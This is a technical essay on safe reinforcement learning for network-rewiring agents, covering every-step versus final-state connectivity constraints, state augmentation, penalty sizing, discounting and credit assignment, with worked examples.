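PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, has a separate operator for each requirement. "Always" requires a constraint to hold at every step, as in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025), and "at end" requires it to hold in the final state. According to *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017), a goal with no operator counts as "at end", so someone who writes only that the network is connected requires it to be connected only in the final state.

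### Six machines in a row

Six machines are connected in a row by the links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F. An agent has six moves, each adding or deleting one link, and uses them to replace the three middle links with A–D, C–F and A–F. A and F are now hubs, each linked to the other and to two more machines. MERW entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.69, which earns a reward of 1.0 at the scale that Doorman and colleagues used.

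The table shows the scores for three orders of the same six moves. As in the study, a penalty of −10 replaces the reward when the network fails the test. Under the every-step rule, that penalty applies if any move leaves the network disconnected.

| Order of moves | Pieces at the start and after each move | Most links at once | Return, final-state rule | Return, every-step rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
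| Delete the three old links, then add the three new ones | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 1.0 | −10 |
| Add A–D, delete B–C, add C–F, delete C–D, add A–F, delete D–E | 1 throughout | 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Add the three new links, then delete the three old ones | 1 throughout | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Deleting first leaves the network disconnected after five of the six moves, and in four pieces at the worst point. An agent trained with a final check has no reason to avoid this order, since all three orders return 1.0. If the experimenter measures the violation rate on final states, it would be zero even for an agent that always deleted first.

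### When a final check detects an earlier violation

There are two cases in which testing the last state is enough to enforce an every-step constraint. The first is that violations are irreversible. If no action leads from outside $F$ back into $F$, an episode that ends in $F$ can never have left it:

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{1}_F(s_t) = \mathbb{1}_F(s_T)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_F(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is in $F$ and 0 otherwise. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* to turn an every-step constraint into a condition on the last state. They contrast a crashed aeroplane with an office that warms to 26 °C in summer when it should be 23 °C. The aeroplane is still wrecked at the end of the episode, but the office may have cooled down by closing time, in which case a final check would miss the violation.

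The check also has to test the part of the state that stays damaged. If a robot arm exceeds its torque limit and cracks a gear, the torque may be back within the limit a moment later. A final check would then have to inspect the gear, because the torque would pass.

In the second case, violations are reversible but the environment records them. The designer adds a flag $b_t$ to the state. It starts at 1 if the first state is acceptable, and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation:

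$$b_0 = \mathbb{1}_F(s_0), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t\,\mathbb{1}_F(s_{t+1})$$

The final check then tests whether $b_T = 1$. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction. In the six-machine example, if the agent deletes the old links first, the flag falls to 0 after the first move and stays 0 until the end, so the episode fails.

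A flag usually removes both advantages that Doorman and colleagues claimed for their final check. Keeping the flag up to date requires testing the constraint at every step, and the agent can no longer use plans that pass through disconnected networks. The final check still saves computation only if the environment records violations anyway, as when a fuse blows.

### What the agent has to see

If the final reward depends on the flag, the agent needs the flag as an input. Suppose the agent in the four-machine network gets three moves instead of two, and a penalty of 10 is subtracted once if the network was ever disconnected. With one move left, the original four links are in place. The agent may have done nothing twice, or it may have deleted C–D and put it back.

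- If it did nothing, its best last move is to delete A–B, which saves 2. Deleting C–D would save 5 but incur the penalty.
- If it deleted and restored C–D, the penalty is already certain. Deleting C–D again saves 5 and costs nothing extra.

The links and the number of moves left are identical in the two cases, but the best move is different. A policy that receives only those inputs has to treat the cases alike. With only those inputs as the state, the decision problem is no longer Markov, and a value estimate would blend two different futures. Adding the flag to the state distinguishes the two cases.

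The remaining time matters for a similar reason, even when the constraint applies only to the final state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent starts in the first state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, and it receives a reward of -1 for each step there. The best plan is to jump at the last possible moment, but an agent can't learn this if it can't tell how much time is left.

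In the rewiring task, splitting the network is harmless if the agent has enough rewirings left to repair it, but a split on the last rewiring is permanent. Suppose a removal that splits the network leads to a final reward of 5 if the agent can repair the split later and −10 if it can't, while a safe removal leads to 2. A learner that averages its experience over nine rewirings, eight of which leave time for a repair, would value the split at $(8 \times 5 - 10)/9 \approx 3.3$, so it would prefer the split every time, including on the last rewiring.

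Doorman and colleagues define the state as the current network, the chosen base node and the node chosen for the new link. The missing flag does no harm, because their constraint doesn't depend on the past. Leaving out the number of remaining rewirings could do harm, particularly because they also tested their agents on budgets from 5% to 25% of the links. Pardo and colleagues found that leaving out the time hurt most when the discount factor was 1, the value Doorman and colleagues used. Pardo and colleagues used a different learning algorithm on simulated robots, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a step counter is easy to add and seems worth trying.

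### From a flag to a budget

Adding a record of past violations to the state is a form of *state augmentation*. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, keep a running budget instead of a yes-or-no flag. The designer sets the total safety cost $d$ that an episode may incur, and the state includes the amount left, $z_t$:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}$$

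Here $l$ is the non-negative safety cost of a step, and $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs, which they set to 1 in their experiments. Their agent minimises a cost that equals the ordinary task cost while $z_t \ge 0$ and a large fixed value at every step once $z_t < 0$.

In the six-machine example, suppose each move that leaves the network in pieces uses 1 unit of the budget. With a budget of 0, $z$ becomes negative at the first split, exactly when the flag would fall. Deleting the old links first would be acceptable with a budget of 5 but not with a budget of 4.

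Because costs can't be negative, a budget that has gone below zero stays there. A single test of its final value, $z_T$, would therefore detect whether the agent exceeded the budget at any point in the episode. Sootla and colleagues instead penalize the agent from the moment it exceeds the budget, so that the signal arrives sooner.

They implemented the method as a wrapper around the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. On a pendulum swing-up task, they tested each method with five random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. Three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every episode with the wrapper, but the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms did not. On more complicated navigation tasks, a few episodes with the wrapper also went over budget.

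Sootla and colleagues then hid $z$ from the agent but kept the extra cost for overspending. On a double pendulum, the agent became overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, presumably because it couldn't tell how close it was to the limit. On the single pendulum, hiding $z$ made little difference. Those episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the budget left at a given moment was similar each time. A designer who tested only on the single pendulum could conclude that the agent doesn't need $z$.

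Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the cost accumulated so far, $c_t$, to the state. If an episode's total cost, $D$, exceeds a limit, the agent receives a total penalty of $\lambda D$. Otherwise it receives no penalty. At the step that crosses the limit, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the whole accumulated cost. At each later step, it is $\lambda$ times that step's cost. Dividing each step's penalty by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discounting.

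The Lagrangian reward $r - \lambda c$ penalises every unit of cost, even in episodes that stay within the limit. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three routes that cost 5, 5 and 3, and a limit of 4. The Lagrangian method penalises all three routes, whereas theirs penalises only the two that exceed the limit. A terminal penalty likewise leaves the full reward to any episode that passes the check.

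They built the method into a DQN, the type of learner used in the rewiring study, by adding $c_t$ to its inputs and changing the reward. On a grid with pits, where the limit on average cost was 2, the modified DQN met the limit after about 1,000 episodes.

Both methods rely on costs that are never negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) allows negative costs, which can represent refuelling. Suppose a car with a 10-unit tank uses 6 units on each of two legs and then takes on 8. Its final total is 4, which is within the budget, but the total reached 12 after the second leg, so the car ran out of fuel during that leg. A final check of the running total would miss this. The designer would need a flag that records whether the total ever exceeded 10, or a check at every step.

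McMahan and Zhu also prove that a policy that ignores the accumulated cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. An agent that doesn't track this cost must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit.

### Plans and live systems

Whether a designer needs a constraint at every step depends partly on whether the intermediate states ever exist outside the simulation. When an agent rewires a simulated network and the operator installs only the final result, a split halfway through the episode disconnects nobody. But if a controller carries out each action on the live network as the agent chooses it, the same split cuts off users.

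Doorman and colleagues don't describe how an operator would carry out the rewiring. Their final check is appropriate if the episode is a plan, but it would be risky if the episode were a list of live commands.

Installing a plan takes several steps too, and a bad order can cause an outage even when the old and new networks both work. McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated data centre in *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014). They rerouted the traffic between two machines from one central switch to another, which meant changing the forwarding rules on the new central switch and on an earlier switch that directs traffic to it. When they updated the earlier switch first, it sent packets to the new central switch before that switch could forward them, and every test packet was lost for a while. Updating the central switch first kept the connection up, but a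 final check would have accepted either order.

*Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (Foerster, Schmid and Vissicchio, 2016) reviews research on keeping a network working during such changes. It covers the properties that operators want to preserve throughout an update and how preserving them affects the update's speed and resource use.

### Adding every new link first

When the requirement is connectivity, adding all the new links before removing any old ones makes any acceptable plan safe to install. Let $E_0$ and $E_T$ be the sets of links in the starting and final networks, both of which are connected.

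1. While the operator is adding links, every intermediate network contains all of $E_0$. Extra links can't disconnect a network, so it stays connected.
2. After the last addition, the network contains both $E_0$ and $E_T$.
3. While the operator is removing old links, every intermediate network still contains all of $E_T$, so it stays connected.

Under this rule, the two constraints are equivalent. If the final network passes its check, every network during installation is also connected, so only the final one needs testing. Doorman and colleagues' agent instead adds a link before removing one within each rewiring. This order does not guarantee connectivity during installation, because the agent may remove an old link before it has added the new links that would replace it.

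The argument works for any requirement that extra links can't break, such as staying connected after any single link fails. If the requirement is instead to keep two groups of machines isolated from each other, the operator should remove all the old links before adding new ones, because adding a link can break the isolation but removing one can't. A network that has to satisfy both kinds of requirement may need a more careful order, or may have no safe order. McClurg and colleagues' tool searches for an order that preserves the properties the operator specifies, and reports failure if there is none.

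Adding new links before removing old ones requires temporary spare links. The six-machine network needs eight links at its peak, although the old and new networks have five each. Machines C and D each need three ports for a while, although each has at most two links in either network. In the 461-node network from the rewiring study, 118 rewirings could require up to 118 spare links beyond the usual 790, or up to 15% more. Similarly, one general method for updating forwarding rules keeps both the old and new rules on the switches during the update, which McClurg and colleagues say effectively doubles the memory required.

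An operator who checks each removal needs only one spare link, provided the old and new networks have the same number of links. The operator adds one new link, removes one old link that is not a bridge, and repeats, as in the second row of the table above. Such an old link always exists. Suppose that after an addition, $k$ old links are still waiting for removal, so $k-1$ new links are still to come. If all $k$ were bridges, removing them would leave $k+1$ pieces, and the remaining $k-1$ new links could not connect them all. But the final network is connected, so at least one of the $k$ links is not a bridge and can be removed safely.

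This takes one bridge search per removal, which for physical links will usually be cheaper than 118 spare cables.

Some changes need no spare links. *Reconfiguration of graphs with connectivity constraints* (Bousquet and Mary, 2018) studies swaps that replace two links, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, with $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ in a single step. It gives a new proof of Taylor's theorem that if each node has as many links in one connected network as in another, a sequence of such swaps leads from one network to the other without ever disconnecting it. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has raised Shannon entropy, because that measure changes only when some machines end up with more or fewer links than they started with.

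## How large the penalty must be

A penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent could gain by breaking the constraint. The necessary size therefore depends on that gain and on how likely the agent is to incur the penalty. With discounting, it also depends on how late the penalty arrives.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent has a safe plan that always passes the final check and returns $A$. It also has a riskier plan that returns a larger amount, $B$, if it passes. The riskier plan fails with probability $q$, and a failure replaces the whole return with $-P$, as in the rewiring study. On average, the riskier plan returns $(1-q)B - qP$. An agent that maximises its average return will therefore choose the riskier plan when

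$$q < \frac{B-A}{B+P}$$

The numerator is the extra return if the riskier plan succeeds, and the denominator is the difference in return between success and failure. For example, if $A = 4$, $B = 5$ and $P = 10$, the agent will accept any risk of failure below 1/15, or 6.7%.

A designer who has a maximum acceptable risk in mind can solve for the penalty instead:

$$P \ge \frac{B-A}{q} - B$$

In the same example, a limit of 1% requires a penalty of 95, and a limit of 0.1% requires 995. Each tenfold reduction in risk requires roughly a tenfold larger penalty, and no finite penalty can enforce a limit of zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement of zero failures as a limiting case of a CMDP, in which the allowed cost is zero or the costs are infinite.

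If the designer subtracts a penalty $p$ from the return instead of replacing the return, the limit becomes $(B-A)/p$. The two rules have the same effect when $p = B + P$, because an agent that fails under the replacement rule loses $B$ as well as $P$.

### The penalty as a price

A terminal penalty acts as a Lagrange multiplier, as shown earlier, and it still does so when it replaces the reward. For a policy $\pi$, let $f(\pi)$ be the probability of failing the final check, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average task reward with failed episodes counted as zero. The average return is then

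$$J(\pi) - P\,f(\pi)$$

A Lagrangian method for the constraint $f(\pi) \le \delta$ maximises the same expression, apart from a constant $P\delta$ that doesn't affect which policy is best. With $P = 10$, each extra percentage point of violation probability lowers the objective by 0.1.

Setting the penalty is different from setting the limit $\delta$. In the four-machine network, with no discounting, the best plan that passes the final check returns 4 and the best plan that fails it returns 7. The agent therefore always disconnects D if the penalty is below 3 and never does if it is above 3. At exactly 3, the two plans and every random mixture of them are equally good. Under a limit of $\delta = 0.1$, the best policy was the mixture that fails in a tenth of episodes, but no penalty makes that mixture the only best policy.

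*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a single decision, where the best policy within the limit takes the unsafe action with probability 0.1. With a penalty of 10, that policy is optimal, but so is always taking the unsafe action. The paper concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. A designer who wants a violation rate of at most 1% therefore can't rely on the penalty and has to measure the rate after training.

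### Tolerated risk in the rewiring study

We can apply the break-even rule to the rewards Doorman and colleagues report. Let $A$ be the trained agent's average scaled reward on the test networks, and suppose a riskier sequence of rewirings would earn 10% more. The penalty $P$ is 10 throughout.

| Network family | Reward $A$, MERW | Tolerated risk, MERW | Reward $A$, Shannon | Tolerated risk, Shannon |
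| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-2 | 1.97 | 1.6% | 54.1 | 7.8% |
| BA-1 (trees) | 1.67 | 1.4% | 16.7 | 5.9% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 1.82 | 1.5% | 10.1 | 4.8% |
| Watts–Strogatz | 2.33 | 1.9% | 92.6 | 8.3% |

For BA-2 networks, the tolerated risk is $0.197/12.167 = 1.6\%$ under MERW and $5.41/69.51 = 7.8\%$ under Shannon entropy. If a disconnected network earned nothing ($P = 0$), the tolerated risk would be $0.1/1.1$, or 9.1%, in every row. So under Shannon entropy the penalty has little effect on these networks, and the agent avoids disconnection mostly because it would lose the entropy reward.

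These percentages are the highest risks an agent would accept for a 10% gain. They don't measure how often the trained agents disconnected a network. The limits are lower for smaller gains, falling to about 0.2% and 0.8% for a 1% gain on BA-2 networks.

The two measures differ so much mainly because Doorman and colleagues scaled the rewards for numerical stability. On BA-2 networks, the Shannon agent would need a penalty of about 275 to have the same tolerated risk as the MERW agent. Setting the penalty as a multiple of the typical reward $A$ would be easier. With $P = kA$ and a possible gain of 10%, the tolerated risk is $0.1/(1.1+k)$ at any reward scale, which gives 0.9% for $k = 10$ and 0.1% for $k = 100$.

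### Where the risk comes from

In the rewiring task, a given action always has the same effect on a given network, so $q$ is always 0 or 1 for an agent that knows the consequences. Such an agent would never choose to end with a disconnected network if it could do better than −10 with a connected one. Even random rewiring lost only about 2 on average in its worst setting, so a penalty of 10 is probably large enough for a perfectly informed agent under both measures.

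The trained agent relies on estimates. Its neural network may fail to distinguish a bridge from a link with a long detour around it, and so give both removals the same value. Q-learning moves that value towards the average of the observed outcomes. In the break-even rule, $q$ is then the share of these similar-looking removals that end in a disconnected network.

Suppose that share is 5% on BA-2 networks, and the other 95% of removals lead to the 10% gain. Under MERW, the average is $0.95 \times 2.167 - 0.05 \times 10 = 1.56$, below the safe 1.97, so the agent keeps the link. Under Shannon entropy, the average is $0.95 \times 59.51 - 0.05 \times 10 = 56.0$, above the safe 54.1, so the agent removes it.

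A larger penalty would make the Shannon agent avoid all of these removals, including the 95% that are harmless, without helping it recognise bridges. A designer could address that underlying problem by marking the bridges in the agent's input.

### When a finite penalty is enough

The break-even rule always leaves some risk acceptable, but Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can rule out violations completely in deterministic systems. The results are compatible because a small probability of failure never arises in such systems.

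Their proof uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is already outside the kernel, although it hasn't hit anything yet. For rewiring with a final check, a network in $c$ pieces is inside the kernel if at least $c-1$ rewirings remain, by the earlier counting argument.

They assume that rewards have upper and lower limits, that failure ends the run, and that every state outside the kernel leads to failure within some fixed number of steps, $T_f$. If $R$ is the largest reward available outside the kernel, the value of any state there is at most

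$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

The first term is the most the agent could earn before failing. The second is the penalty after the longest possible delay. Raising $p$ lowers this bound without limit. Inside the kernel, the agent can always stay safe, so the values there have a lower bound that doesn't depend on $p$. Leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying once $p$ exceeds some finite threshold $p^*$, even when leaving brings an immediate reward.

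Past that threshold, the optimal policy is the best safe policy. It never incurs the penalty, so making the penalty larger doesn't change the agent's behaviour or return.

The guarantee covers every state in the kernel, so it can require a larger penalty than the starting state alone would. In the four-machine network, any penalty above 3 is enough for an agent that begins with the original links. But an agent that has deleted A–B, perhaps while exploring, could still gain 5 by deleting C–D with its last move, so the penalty must exceed 5 to prevent that too.

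Massiani and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly for a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it crosses the shelf, which takes 5 units, and earns nothing after it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks. This reward is badly designed, since it pays the robot to fall. With rewards shrinking by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) per unit of time, their formula gives these thresholds:

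| Duration of the fall | Smallest sufficient penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 295 |

A longer fall lets the robot collect more reward and delays the penalty. The delay matters more here because the penalty threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure.

Another of their examples shows how much the threshold depends on the task reward. A satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite earns 1 at its target position with no radial motion, and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. If the reward instead discourages speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe manoeuvres then lose more reward than failing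 quickly does.

### A formula for the penalty

The exact threshold is usually impossible to calculate, because the designer would have to know the viability kernel and the values inside it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a bound that needs much less information. They too assume a deterministic environment, and that once a violation has become unavoidable it happens within $H$ steps. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and pays $C$ at every step. Safe actions are then always worth more than unsafe ones if

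$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards for a single step.

The proof compares the best possible unsafe future with the worst possible safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps, and then loses $C$ at every later step. After a safe action, it can stay safe and earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. The condition on $C$ makes the second total larger.

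To compare $C$ with a terminal penalty, we need a single payment of the same value. A cost of $C$ at every step forever is worth $C/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment it begins. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound gives:

| Steps until an unavoidable violation, $H$ | Cost per step, $C$ | Equivalent single penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
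| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The bound is practical when bad decisions have consequences soon, as with a robot that falls within a few steps of losing its balance. When the check comes only at the end of an episode, hundreds of steps can separate a fatal decision from the penalty. The penalty required by the formula is then very large if the discount factor is below 1.

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm that recalculates $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. The algorithm also learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards comparable to those of several other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

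### Random outcomes and the Minmax penalty

When outcomes are random, the agent may be unable to avoid all risk, so the aim is then to make a violation as unlikely as possible. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that achieves this for every possible task reward.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and a penalty $P$ if it ends in lava. A short path takes 5 steps and ends in lava with probability 0.1, while a detour takes 15 steps and is safe. The agent will take the detour only if $-5 - 0.1P < -15$, so $P$ must exceed 100. The penalty must be larger when the safer path removes less risk. If the short path's risk were only 1%, $P$ would have to exceed 1,000.

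Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore bound the penalty using two properties of the environment. The *diameter*, $D$, is roughly the longest time the agent can take to finish an episode. The *controllability*, $C$ (unrelated to the cost $C$ above), is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of a violation. A penalty larger than

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

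is enough, where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the limits on the reward per step. This is a worst-case version of the break-even rule. A less safe policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in task reward, and it raises the probability of a violation by at least $C$, which costs at least $PC$.

For some task rewards, the optimal policy is safe even with a smaller penalty than this, so an earlier form of the theorem was wrong to claim that a smaller penalty always leaves the optimal policy unsafe. Suppose an agent can leave a room through a safe door for a reward of 1 or through an unsafe window for a reward of 0. Both $D$ and $C$ are 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the agent would choose the door with no penalty. The satellite with a reward only at its target is a similar case.

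The 2024 version replaces the exact value with lower and upper bounds, and adds that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. A penalty below the Minmax value fails for at least one possible task reward, but may still work for the one the designer is using.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by calculating the optimal policy for a short chain of states under different penalties. Penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and penalties that were too large slowed learning. They found the same pattern in a grid with lava when they varied the penalty from 0 to −5. They also had the agent learn the penalty from its own value estimates during training. A fairly small penalty was enough when the agent's moves were reliable, but when they made it slip more often, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer route around the lava.

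They then tried the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, on a task where the robot has to reach a goal without touching any hazards. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less often than agents trained with standard constrained methods and a cost limit of zero. It also had lower returns, partly because the task rewarded every movement towards the goal and the safer routes were less direct.

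*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the method, in which the agent records its highest and lowest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty. This version has no extra settings to tune, and it would adjust to the reward scale automatically, which would have been useful in the rewiring study.

Feedback could make the penalty keep growing unless the designer capped it or excluded states in which the network is in too many pieces to repair. Such a state has value $-P$, so the difference between the highest and lowest values is larger than $P$ whenever the highest is positive.

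### Violations that don't end the episode

All three results assume that a violation ends the episode. A final check fits this assumption well because it tests the network only when the episode is over.

If an agent can break a constraint that applies at every step and then carry on earning rewards, the penalty must outweigh those later rewards too. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to this case with a higher threshold, because discounting limits how much the agent can earn after a failure. Without discounting, a long enough episode could make any fixed penalty too small.

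### How discounting shrinks a late penalty

A penalty that arrives after $t$ steps is discounted to $\gamma^t$ times its size at the agent's first decision. The table shows the discounted value of a −10 penalty for different episode lengths. The first two lengths come from rewiring episodes on a 30-node Watts–Strogatz network and on the 461-node network.

| Discount factor | After 27 steps | After 354 steps | After 500 steps |
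| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.999 | −9.7 | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| 0.99 | −7.6 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.58 | less than 0.01 in size | less than 0.01 in size |

If all the task reward also arrives at the last step, discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the break-even risk stays the same. The tolerated risks in Doorman and colleagues' work would therefore have been the same with a discount factor of 0.99, although every final reward would have had a small discounted value at the start of the episode.

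The problem arises when the agent earns rewards along the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 0.07 on the first step outweighs a certain penalty of 10 after 500 steps. With 10 steps left, the same penalty is worth about −9. The agent would therefore be less careful near the beginning of the episode than near the end, which is dangerous if early mistakes are irreversible.

Making the penalty larger is one way to compensate for discounting. A penalty of about 1,520 would be worth −10 at the start of a 500-step episode, but it would be worth almost −1,400 with 10 steps left. If every episode has a fixed length, a discount factor of 1 is simpler.

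The other option is to apply the penalty sooner. Massiani and colleagues suggest that if one doomed state always leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. In the rewiring task, the designer would apply the penalty as soon as the network has too many pieces for the remaining rewirings to reconnect.

### Why larger penalties slow learning

In theory, any penalty above the threshold works equally well. In practice, a very large one makes the agent's experience harder to learn from.

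Suppose that early in training an agent earns 2 in 80% of episodes and fails the final check in the other 20%, for a return of $-P$. The standard deviation of its return is then $0.4(2+P)$, which is 4.8 for a penalty of 10 and about 401 for a penalty of 1,000. To estimate its average return with a standard error of 0.2, the agent would need about 580 episodes with the smaller penalty and about 4 million with the larger one. It could easily miss a rewiring strategy that improves the entropy reward by 10%, because that improvement would be small compared with the variation caused by occasional penalties.

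A larger penalty also magnifies the effect of small errors in the agent's risk estimates. If the agent thinks that a harmless plan worth 2 has a 1% chance of failing, it will value the plan at 1.88 with a penalty of 10, but at about −8 with a penalty of 1,000. It may then choose a much worse plan that it has tried more often.

The designer can reduce this problem by giving the agent a good policy to start from. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step as baselines. In a task with a simulated four-rotor drone, those agents started with a policy that could already follow a flight path, to "avoid poor initial exploration". Starting from a trained policy is riskier when the task reward favours violations. An agent first trained without a penalty on the four-machine network would start by disconnecting D, and would have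 to unlearn this after the penalty was added.

Neural networks also weaken the theoretical guarantee. The proof by Massiani and colleagues assumes that the agent values each state correctly, so a penalty for doomed states does not change the values of safe states. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so a large penalty for some states can lower its value estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with a neural network, and expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough.

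The break-even rule can provide a starting point. For MERW entropy on trees, where the average reward was 1.67, a penalty of about 165 would limit the tolerated risk to 0.1% for a 10% gain. The designer could train agents with penalties of 10, 50 and 165, measure the violation rate and entropy gain for each, and choose the smallest penalty that meets the requirement.

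## How the signal reaches earlier decisions

A penalty at the end of an episode helps only if the learner connects it with the decision that caused the failure. Doorman and colleagues' agent makes about four rewirings, or twelve decisions, on a 30-node tree. Suppose its third decision, the first removal, cuts off part of the network, and no later rewiring reconnects it. The agent receives −10 after decision 12, nine decisions after the mistake.

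### One step back per update

In basic Q-learning, the penalty moves back one decision per episode. If all estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the first failed episode changes only the estimate for decision 12, which falls to −5. In the second episode, the estimate for decision 11 falls to −2.5 because that decision leads to a state that now looks bad. The estimate for decision 3 doesn't change until the tenth episode.

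The table shows the estimates if the agent repeats the same twelve decisions each time, with no discounting.

| Failed episodes | Decision 3 | Decision 6 | Decision 9 | Decision 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 | −9.7 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −1.7 | −8.3 | −10.0 |
| 20 | −5.9 | −9.4 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 30 | −9.8 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |

With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for decision 3 would need about 97 failures to reach −5, compared with 19 here.

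In real episodes the agent chooses among several actions, which slows the penalty further. Q-learning values a state by the highest estimate among its actions. If the network is still in two pieces at decision 12, every possible removal leads to failure. But if the agent has tried only four of five possible removals, the fifth still has an estimate of 0, so the state's value is also 0. The penalty moves back to decision 11 only after the agent has tried all five, whereas a positive reward would move back after a single success.

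A deep Q-network reduces both problems. It stores past moves and reuses them, so the penalty can move back a step without a new episode, and it can generalise from one removal to similar ones. Another option is a multi-step return, which adds up the next $n$ rewards before relying on an estimate. With $n = 10$, the penalty reaches decision 3 in one update. But decision 3 is then also penalised for whatever the agent did in the next nine decisions, including random exploration.

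Even short delays in reward can affect what agents learn. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, used a grid game in which agents must cross two lasers to reach the exits, and can block a beam so that others can pass. They gave a bonus the first time each agent crossed each laser, delayed by zero to four steps. The number of rewards stayed the same, but over 30 random seeds, agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner.

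### Shared blame in a policy gradient

REINFORCE has no such delay, but it gives all twelve decisions the same return.

In the earlier example, an agent earns 2 in 80% of episodes and −10 in the rest, for an average of −0.4. If the baseline is that average, a failed episode lowers the probability of all twelve actions with a weight of −9.6, and a successful one raises it with a weight of 2.4. For an action that has no effect on the outcome, these changes cancel on average, since $0.2 \times (-9.6) + 0.8 \times 2.4 = 0$.

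A state-dependent baseline can narrow the blame to fewer decisions. If the current policy never repairs this kind of split, the network's value is −10 from decision 3 onwards. Subtracting that value removes the blame from decisions 4 to 12, but decisions 1 and 2 still share it with decision 3. Comparing the estimated values immediately before and after each decision would single out decision 3, where the value falls from −0.4 to −10. But the learner has to estimate these values from the same late penalty, so they help little early in training.

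### Too many failures, or too few

If every episode in a batch fails, every return is −10, the baseline also becomes −10, and the policy gradient is zero. Without a baseline, the learner makes whatever it tried less likely but gets no information about what to do instead. Schmid and colleagues encountered a similar problem with a reward that the agent received only if it had reached its target at the end, and they note that such rewards can make learning slow or even unstable.

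Long episodes make this more likely. By the earlier estimate, about 40% of random episodes with four rewirings on a tree avoid a split. At the same rate, 1.2% would avoid one with 20 rewirings, and about one in 7,500 with 40. Training on small networks probably helped Doorman and colleagues, because many of their agents' episodes would have succeeded from the start.

Once the agent is fairly good, it has few failures to learn from. If 1% of twelve-step episodes fail, one stored move in 1,200 carries the penalty. A random batch of 32 moves contains at least one such move about 2.6% of the time, or once in 38 updates. Doorman and colleagues' training on trees left about 6,700 episodes after random exploration had fallen to its minimum. A 1% violation rate would give about 67 failures, spread over 600 training networks.

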